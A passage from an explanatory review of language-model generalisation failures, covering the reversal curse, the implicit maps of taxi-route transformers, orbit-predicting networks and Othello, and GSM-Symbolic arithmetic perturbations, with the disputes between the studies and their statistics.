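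*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that training on a collection of texts is essentially the same problem as training on those texts written backwards. A model trained on the backwards texts would learn to get from B to A but not from A to B, so predicting from left to right is not a handicap in itself.

### An inconsistency without a shortcut

The networks in the earlier cases had learned a rule that failed when some cue changed. BERT's errors on HANS, for example, all leaned towards "entailment", as expected if it relied on shared words. Such a cue is hard to find here. The name determines the description, so GPT-3 uses the intended feature when it answers the forward question. For the reverse question it seems to have learned no rule, since it is no more likely to produce the right name than any other.

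Word order is the closest thing to a spurious cue in this failure, but it is not a spurious correlation in the sense used here. It resembles one because the name came first only by accident of the data, the failure appears after a distribution shift, and training on both orders removes the failure, much as balancing removes a cue. But every sentence in the name-first set has the same order, and a property that never varies cannot help a model predict which description belongs to which name.

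### Order, meaning or storage

A model might fail to reverse a fact because of the order of the training text, or because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by training small GPT-style networks from scratch on invented family facts. For some of the people in these facts, the training text contained only sentences like "A is the father of B". The researchers then asked the networks about those people in two ways.

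| Question | Needs the inverse relation? | Order compared with training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | Yes | Same | Above 95% at best |
| Who is the father of B? | No | Reversed | Far lower |

The networks had trouble with the second question, whereas ignorance of inverses should have caused trouble with the first. They showed a similar gap between the two orders for symmetric relations such as "friend", which require no knowledge of a separate inverse. The gap almost vanished for facts about jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

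The networks may have answered the son question by recalling the name that followed A, without understanding "son". With 2,000 sets of training facts, they scored above 95% on such questions but almost 0% when a prompt gave them a similar fact about new people. With more training facts, they did learn to apply the rule to new people. Either way, ignorance of inverses can't explain their failure on the father question, because that question uses the same relation as the training sentence. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether their explanation holds for models already trained on ordinary text.

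A third account concerns how networks store people and things. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers on facts in which each person had a single symbol. The networks saw many facts in both directions and had to reverse others they had seen in only one. They succeeded, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.98. A network trained autoregressively on one order of a fact can therefore reverse it if it has learned how to do so from other facts.

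Real names consist of several pieces, and Wang and Sun suggest that this causes two problems. A network may build one representation of Mary Stone when it reads her name and an unrelated one when it has to produce it. People with similar names may also interfere with each other. If α and β are the patterns of activity that two names produce in a layer, a training step of size η changes the representation a of the first person by

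Δa = −η‖α‖²·gₐ − η(α·β)·g_b

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for the two people. The last term is zero only if the patterns do not overlap or there is nothing to learn about the second person. Otherwise, learning about one person also shifts the representation of the other.

Wang and Sun tested this with a design that predicts the internal representation of the next person instead of the words in that person's name. It could reverse facts, but it did worse as more people shared a first or last name. It also required knowing in advance where in the network those representations were.

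The order and storage accounts are compatible. The order of the text determines which path training strengthens directly, and the way the network stores names may determine whether the other path benefits. Zhu and colleagues also trained their networks on many facts in both directions, but with three-part names, and reversal still failed. Their experiment is good evidence against the missing-inverse account but does not test the storage account. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) attributes the failure to a bias in how models recall facts and finds that success depends strongly on the structure of the training documents.

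### Reversed text, hidden words and identity statements

The most direct fix is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by adding a copy of each training text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. With the same total computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones. The researchers argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts appear rarely even in trillions of words.

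Another way to reduce the problem is to change what the model is trained to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The paper's fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides, and they write by starting with every word hidden and filling them in. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several models on facts stated in one direction only. The table shows the results for T-REx, a set of facts that link one item to another.

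| Model | Type | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoregressive | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Autoregressive | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A model trained to fill in the blank in "_ is B" with A can also learn to complete "B is _", even though the blank is on the other side of B. Jeon and colleagues explain this transfer by writing B's contribution to the score for A as a product of two factors, α·s(B→A). The attention weight α depends on the positions of the blank and of B, but the stored score s(B→A) does not. Training on "_ is B" raises the stored score, which the model can then use to complete "B is _".

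They checked this by changing how a one-layer model represents position, using sequences of ten symbols. Accuracy in the reverse direction was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored information. It was 43.1% with RoPE, which most current language models use and which applies position only to attention. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance term to the attention scores. Accuracy in the trained direction was at least 98% with all three methods.

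In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry questioned whether such models store one fact that works both ways. They trained BERT to fill in hidden words in sentences about Berglund's invented people, and it answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly. When they never hid the name that the reverse question asks for during training, the score fell to 0%. The model apparently needed direct practice at getting from B to A.

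Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found the two far apart. Given the difference in activity between two facts, a linear classifier could not reliably tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the networks probably store a fact and its reverse separately, although they could not rule out a nonlinear link between them.

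The model that Jeon and colleagues analyse also has two entries, since s(A→B) and s(B→A) are different numbers. Masked training raises both because it sometimes hides B and sometimes hides A. If large networks work the same way, their answers can agree in both directions even if they have no general ability to reverse a fact. Correcting one entry might then leave the other out of date. Berglund and colleagues mention a related result for autoregressive models, where a method for editing a stored fact changed it in one direction only.

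The "identity bridge" keeps autoregressive training and adds seemingly uninformative statements to the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented couples. The training data stated that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. When asked who Bob's wife was, the model answered correctly about half the time, whereas it almost never did after training on the husband facts alone.

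Ma and colleagues prove that the idea works in a one-layer transformer, if the vectors for "husband" and "wife" point in opposite directions. Gradient descent there favours the table of associations with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values, a measure of its complexity) that fits the data. A simplified table for one couple shows why this helps:

| From | To Alice | To Bob |
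|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The identity statements set the diagonal entries to 1, and the husband fact sets the top-right entry to 1, so only the bottom-left entry, x, is free. The norm is about 2.24 if x = 0 and 2 if x = 1, so the simplest table includes the missing path from Bob to Alice. Without the identity statements, only the top-right entry has to be 1, and the simplest table has zeros everywhere else.

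In practice, the method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long (tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text), which fits Wang and Sun's suspicion about names. The extra data also taught the model a shortcut. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer repeats a name from the question, so the model learned to copy names. Early in training it did this almost every time, answering, for example, that Bob's wife is Bob. When the extra data used the simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" instead, the model never learned to reverse facts.

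### Frontier models in 2026

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked direct questions, whose answer is the item that comes later in the source text, and reverse questions, whose answer is the earlier item. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known only if the model correctly answered two direct and two reverse questions about it.

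The frontier models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer without written reasoning. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form. When the models could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped especially with reverse questions.

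Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure to recall knowledge that the model already has. The multiple-choice result does not quite establish this, because a model can confirm the right option using only the forward direction. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall where it first played. Written reasoning might help in the same way, by producing candidates that the model can check. The test for encoding also runs forwards, so the model could still lack a separate entry for the reverse direction.

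The Wikipedia test probably understates the problem for facts that a model was trained on in only one order, because other pages may state the same facts in reverse. When Jeon and colleagues controlled the order, Qwen-3.5, a reasoning model, learned at least 99% of the parent-and-child facts in the trained direction but got at most 3% of the reversed facts right.

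## A route-finding model with an impossible map of Manhattan

The reversal curse concerns single facts, but a street map joins thousands of them. A network that had learned the map would give consistent directions on any route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, but the map implied by their routes contained streets that cannot exist. As with BERT on the logic puzzles, the fault was not visible in the near-perfect score.

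### Three sets of routes

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example consists of a starting intersection and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "north, north-east, east" and an end marker. The network learns to predict the next item and is never given the map. The researchers made three training sets and trained a separate network on each.

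| Routes | How the researchers made them | Examples | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Shortest path between the two ends of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Perturbed | The same, after random changes to street lengths that imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random | Random turns from a random starting point | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

Given pairs of intersections that were not in the training data, all three networks produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path in 97% of cases.

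### Why one legal turn proves little

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why next-move accuracy is a weak measure. The board has seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring every earlier move, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A stricter test has to look further ahead. The researchers took theirs from the theory of deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. In the taxi problem, a state is the current intersection together with the destination, and the inputs are turns. If L(q) is the set of all continuations that are legal from state q, the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s implies that, in the smallest automaton for a task,

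L(q₁) = L(q₂) if and only if q₁ = q₂

This gives two tests. In the compression test, two routes that end in the same state must allow the same continuations. In the distinction test, two routes that end in different states must differ in at least one continuation.

Both tests use a four-by-four grid of intersections with two-way streets. A taxi starts at the south-west corner, (1, 1), where the first number is the column and the second the row. For simplicity, the example omits the destination. The continuation to check is "east, east".

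| | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| First route | North, east, ending at (2, 2) | North, east, ending at (2, 2) |
| Second route | East, north, ending at (2, 2) | East, east, north, ending at (3, 2) |
| Where "east, east" is legal | After both routes | After the first route only |
| Passing answer | Allows it after both | Allows it after the first only |
| Failing answer | Allows it after one but not the other | Allows it after both |

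All four directions are legal at both (2, 2) and (3, 2), so the next turn alone doesn't distinguish the two places. Two steps east do, because the second takes a taxi that started at (3, 2) off the grid.

Compression is a form of invariance, so a model that allows every continuation passes it, but such a model fails the distinction test.

### The scores

A transformer gives every turn some probability, so the researchers counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%. For compression, they sampled 30 continuations after one route in a pair, and the pair failed if the model rejected any of them after the other route. Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of continuations truly separating two places that also separate them in the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct.

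| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Perturbed | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no network was perfect. The networks violated the compression rule in 90%, 95% and 50% of cases. When the researchers tested continuations of only one turn, the random-route network's compression score rose from 50% to 100%, so its contradictions appeared only in continuations of more than one turn.

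The 50% figure depends heavily on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-route network scored 79% on compression and 97% on distinction recall, which is much closer to a coherent map. At 0.0001%, compression reached 99% but recall fell to 11%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. That is clearly right for the other two networks, but it is uncertain how incoherent this one is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a different method, partly to avoid such sensitive thresholds.

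The researchers also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further clues consistently in only 21% of cases.

### Drawing the implied map

To map the random-route network's errors, the researchers asked it for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. A program then built a map from these routes, starting with Manhattan's real intersections and no streets. Whenever a turn matched a real street, the program added that street. Otherwise, it invented one, choosing the street that made sense of as much of the remaining route as possible. It allowed at most four streets out of an intersection and none longer than half a mile.

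The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Even with these invented streets, the program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

A network with a good map might also produce false streets if it made occasional random mistakes. To test this, the researchers changed a direction at random in about 20% of a set of correct routes, matching the share that the network had got wrong. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes. However, the program drew the impossible streets to explain the network's routes and did not find them inside the network.

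### Detours

In the detour experiment, each turn had a fixed chance of being replaced by another legal turn, and a route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of rides the networks completed legally when the replacement turns were chosen at random.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
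| Perturbed routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In the experiment, the 1% was the chance of a detour at each turn, and no particular streets stayed closed. The shortest routes average about 39 turns, and a ride of that length avoids every detour with probability 0.99³⁹, or about 68%. When each detour was the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 66% of rides succeeded. These figures are close enough to suggest that a single detour usually made a ride fail, although rides vary in length and the measured rate has a standard error of about five points.

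A network can predict the next turn almost perfectly and still fail in this way because the ordinary test uses shortest routes, on which the taxi never has to recover from a wrong turn. After a forced wrong turn, the list of directions no longer resembles anything in the training data. A driver with a map could work out the new position and plan again from there, but a network that has only learned how shortest routes usually continue has no map to use. Closing a few streets in a real city would cause the same kind of distribution shift.

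Random routes wander and double back, so they include many more of the turns available at each intersection. The random-route network also had the most training data, but size alone does not explain its advantage. The network trained on perturbed routes handled detours no better than the one trained on shortest routes, despite having about 14 times as much training text and 17 times as many parameters.

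### Accurate orbits without one law of gravity

The same group next asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits would learn the law behind them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

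The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force. They applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned a different formula for each sample, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance. Yet when the predictions came from a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

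The same law governs every simulated system, so five different formulas show that the network's predictions are inconsistent as well as inaccurate. But the network does not necessarily contain five laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for poor predictions, so these predictions may have followed no simple law at all.

The group also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the force at 10 of 450 points in an orbit, without identifying it as a force, and asked them to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor.

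Two papers from February 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was meant to measure. When they repeated the experiment, fine-tuning made the network discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a simple predictor that reads a network's internal activity, they recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90. Fine-tuning could reduce that correlation to about 0.05.

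Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead blame the way the network received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, predicting position linearly from these vectors gave an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute accurate distances or gravitational forces.

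The remedy in *From Kepler to Newton* was to use continuous coordinates and add noise to the past positions during training, which stops small errors from building up. The network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. To get a Newtonian model, Liu and colleagues also restricted how far back it could look. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

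A network given only a planet's last two positions cannot fit a whole ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration from the planet's current position. This worked on simplified orbits around a sun of constant mass, which is an easier problem than recovering the full law for suns and planets of many masses.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether the original network had learned the physics. Both could be right, because Liu and colleagues examined the vectors that enter the network, while Internò and colleagues examined its later activity. But a probe can find information that a network does not use. In the taxi study, a probe of the shortest-route network identified the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the network still failed after detours.

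### The Othello reply

The best-known evidence that networks can form coherent internal maps comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. A nonlinear probe could read the position of the pieces from the network's activity, and editing this internal board could change the moves the network predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The editing experiments are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show the network uses the internal board to predict moves.

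Later work has extended the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learned similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues' own automaton tests support this reply for one Othello network but not for another.

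| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship | 0% | 65% | 27% | 5% |

Without detours, both networks played legal games 100% of the time. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games cover fewer positions, much as the shortest taxi routes leave out wrong turns. Varied training data therefore seems to matter in both settings. The tests can also identify a coherent model.

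The orbit paper is more sceptical about Othello. When its networks had to learn new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal, which suggests that they had learned only as much of the board as they needed. Something about the board did carry over, though, because training on Othello raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

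### Inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the original taxi result in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). They averaged the random-route network's activity at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern. By comparing new activity with these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A probe for streets identified the correct next intersection after a turn in 89.2% of cases.

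To check whether the network used these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with that of another intersection near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. When the replacement pattern came from a random intersection, this happened in only 8%.

Beckmann and colleagues therefore attribute the impossible streets to a network that has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activity. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can take over, and the network then proposes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. The signal weakens sharply when a taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20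 turns from its destination. Both conditions held for 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in rides like those used to draw the map.

The same account changes what a failed compression test means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the network's activity showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, so it lost track of its position only during the continuation. A faulty map therefore did not cause its contradictory answers.

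They also strengthened the correct position signal after every turn. Compression rose from 52% to 69%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Errors in tracking position therefore explain some of the network's failures, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

This defence applies only to networks trained on random routes. The researchers could identify 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-route network, and 17.1% in the perturbed-route network. Both networks did represent the direction of the destination internally. Knowing the rough direction may work as a shortcut on familiar routes, but it does not tell a driver which streets exist after a detour.

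In the run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, a network trained on random routes learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. It first grouped intersections with the same exits, much as the Othello networks grouped boards with the same legal moves. The grouping partly remained and made some errors harmless, because when the network mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

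The training task matters as well as the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on Manhattan rides to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. This method had a compression score of 71%, the highest of those the paper compared. When Beckmann and colleagues tried it on a small random-route network, the share of streets that their probe recovered rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the success rate with detours barely changed, from 77.5% to 78.5%.

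## Arithmetic word problems with misleading wording

The taxi networks failed when a detour took them off familiar routes. In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for a similar weakness in language models by altering the wording of school arithmetic problems. They concluded in *GSM-Symbolic* that the models of the time were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. Critics have since disputed both the size of the effect and its cause, and in a 2026 rerun, accuracy hardly dropped once ambiguous sentences were excluded.

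### Templates made from school problems

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that need only the four basic operations. It has been online since 2021, so a model may have seen the test problems and their answers during training. To create new versions, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test problems into templates. One problem describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template replaces each number with a variable, gives each variable a permitted range, and sets conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 test sets of 100 problems.

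The answer should stay the same when the names in a problem change, which is the invariance constraint, and should follow the formula when the numbers change. The researchers gave 25 models eight worked examples and asked them to solve each problem step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, including on a further test that added an irrelevant sentence.

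| Model (2024) | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The paper claims that new names and numbers lowered the score of every model, but its results show small gains for o1-mini and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For five models, it also lists identical scores on the altered problems for the base and instruction-tuned versions, probably because of a copying error. The largest drop it reports, from 50% to 25.6% for Gemma 7B, belongs to one of these pairs, so it is best ignored.

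Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers. The researchers also added clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A further price cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one such clause and to 44.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed above 92% throughout. Models have more chances to make mistakes on longer problems, so this drop is weak evidence that they rely on shortcuts.

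### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant sentences had the largest effect. In one altered problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has.

- Correct: 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190.
- o1-mini and Llama 3 8B: 44 + 58 + (2 × 44 − 5) = 185.

The subtraction is wrong because small kiwis still count toward the total. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at current prices, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is what he should pay now, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

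Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. A model can do well on such problems with the shortcut of using every number and picking the operation from a nearby word, so that "smaller" means subtract and "discount" means multiply. The models' errors are consistent with this shortcut because they follow the misleading wording, as BERT's did on HANS.

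GPT-4o got 94.9% of the altered problems right without the extra sentence and 63.1% with it. If the two sets are otherwise alike, at least 31.8% of its answers went from right to wrong, so the violation rate is at least that high.

Most of the models tested barely improved when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of a deep flaw that neither examples nor further training would easily fix. However, *Cutting Through the Noise* found that irrelevant numbers lowered earlier models' scores by about 26% in relative terms, and that fine-tuning on problems with such numbers improved those scores.

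### Whether the drops exceed chance

A score on 100 problems is a rough measurement. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* treats each answer as a biased coin toss. If a model gets each problem right with probability p, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation, in percentage points, of

100 · √(p(1 − p)/100)

For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.82, the expected standard deviation is 3.8 points. The standard deviation across the 50 test sets was 3.4 points, so the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking is no more than one would expect from a model that sometimes makes mistakes.

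The drop from the original problems is uncertain for the same reason. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on a single set of 100 original problems. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 80% to 93%, which includes the 82.1% it scored on the altered versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the original score as exact. They now concede that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions.

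They also point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals. That looks unlikely to be luck, but all the models answered the same 100 problems. If the originals happened to have easier numbers than the altered versions, nearly every model would score higher on them.

They did have easier numbers. The toy template allows totals from 100 to 500, so it cannot even generate the original problem with its 62 toys. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed the shift across the whole dataset and re-tested 20 of the open models. Their statistical model compares each original with its own variants, which allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. (For the other 12, a drop of a few points may still be real, because 100 originals are too few to detect it reliably.)

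They then added a measure of how large a problem's numbers are:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers n written as digits in the problem

The original toy problem has γ ≈ 5.1. A version with 300 toys, including 90 blocks, 60 animals and 50 rings, has γ ≈ 7.9. With γ taken into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

### Memory, cues and arithmetic

A model can lose points on an altered problem for at least three reasons, and each leaves different traces.

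| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| It memorised the published problem | High score on the original, lower with any new numbers, even small ones |
| It follows a surface cue | Errors in the direction the wording suggests |
| It miscalculates | More errors as numbers grow, fewer when a program does the arithmetic |

Miscalculation explains a good part of the drop for some models. Using measured error rates on plain sums, the ICLR Blogposts essay estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations in the toy problem correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers of about the original size, but 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap is only 0.8 points. The estimate rests on one template and assumes subtraction is as hard as addition.

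Długosz and colleagues separated the causes further by changing the prompt. When they asked for a short Python program to do the arithmetic, the drop disappeared for Phi-2, which suggests that it could set up the calculation but not carry it out. The smallest Gemma model recovered when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, so it may have had trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. The researchers attribute the drop in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, to learned patterns, after finding that number size did not account for it. This diagnosis is the weakest because they reached it by elimination. The drop in those two models appeared only with the original prompt format, and the researchers accept that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same result.

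Memorisation is hard to establish. The small effect of new names is not evidence against it, since a memorised answer stays right when only the names change. Stronger evidence of memorisation would be a model that still answers 14 to the toy problem after its numbers have changed.

Neither memorization nor faulty arithmetic can explain the errors that models make when a problem includes an irrelevant sentence. Memorization can't explain them because both sets of problems being compared were altered, and faulty arithmetic can't because 88 − 5 = 83 is correct. The remaining explanations are that the model follows a surface cue or that it interprets the question differently.

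### What a careful reader would do

People seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader might take the mention of five small kiwis to mean that Oliver should leave them out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 2024 models were making such reasonable guesses, and tests the idea on newer models.

Apple never released its problems with irrelevant sentences, so the post uses new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting sentence for each of 1,000 altered problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each sentence was irrelevant and passed only 117. It rejected a sentence in which three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. It passed one in which four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls.

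With all the sentences included, the rerun reproduced the 2024 result. On the 117 sentences that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. Because GPT-4o was among the models that did badly in 2024, its smaller loss here suggests that ambiguous sentences caused much of its original drop, rather than that models have improved since.

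The filter may have removed valid test problems. If GPT-5.5 also tends to treat irrelevant numbers as relevant, it would have labelled as ambiguous the problems that expose this error. A second auditor, Claude Opus, passed 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the drops remained statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is somewhat reassuring. But at least one published example from 2024, Liam's problem, has only one sensible reading, because it gives current prices and asks for the current cost. Without the original dataset, nobody can count how many of its sentences were also unambiguous.

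How people would score is also unknown. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they would not expect the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only names change, but they tested no pupils. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), which ran an earlier test of this kind, cites psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults worse at solving problems. But Webson, Loo and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, found that people reliably ignore irrelevant instructions. Neither result comes from the kiwi problem or similar problems, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 63%.

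The LessWrong post is the most direct evidence on recent models, but it is limited to three models, one of them old, and 117 problems. It still shows that the 2024 drops in score do not reliably predict how 2026 models perform when the extra sentence is clearly irrelevant. A high score on the other altered problems would show less, because Apple published those in 2024 and newer models may have trained on them.

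### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

The cue in the kiwi problem is a word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grammatical pattern can also be a cue. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If this pattern appeared mainly in questions about places in a model's training data, the model might answer "France" from the pattern and the name alone. A model still answered "France" when given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

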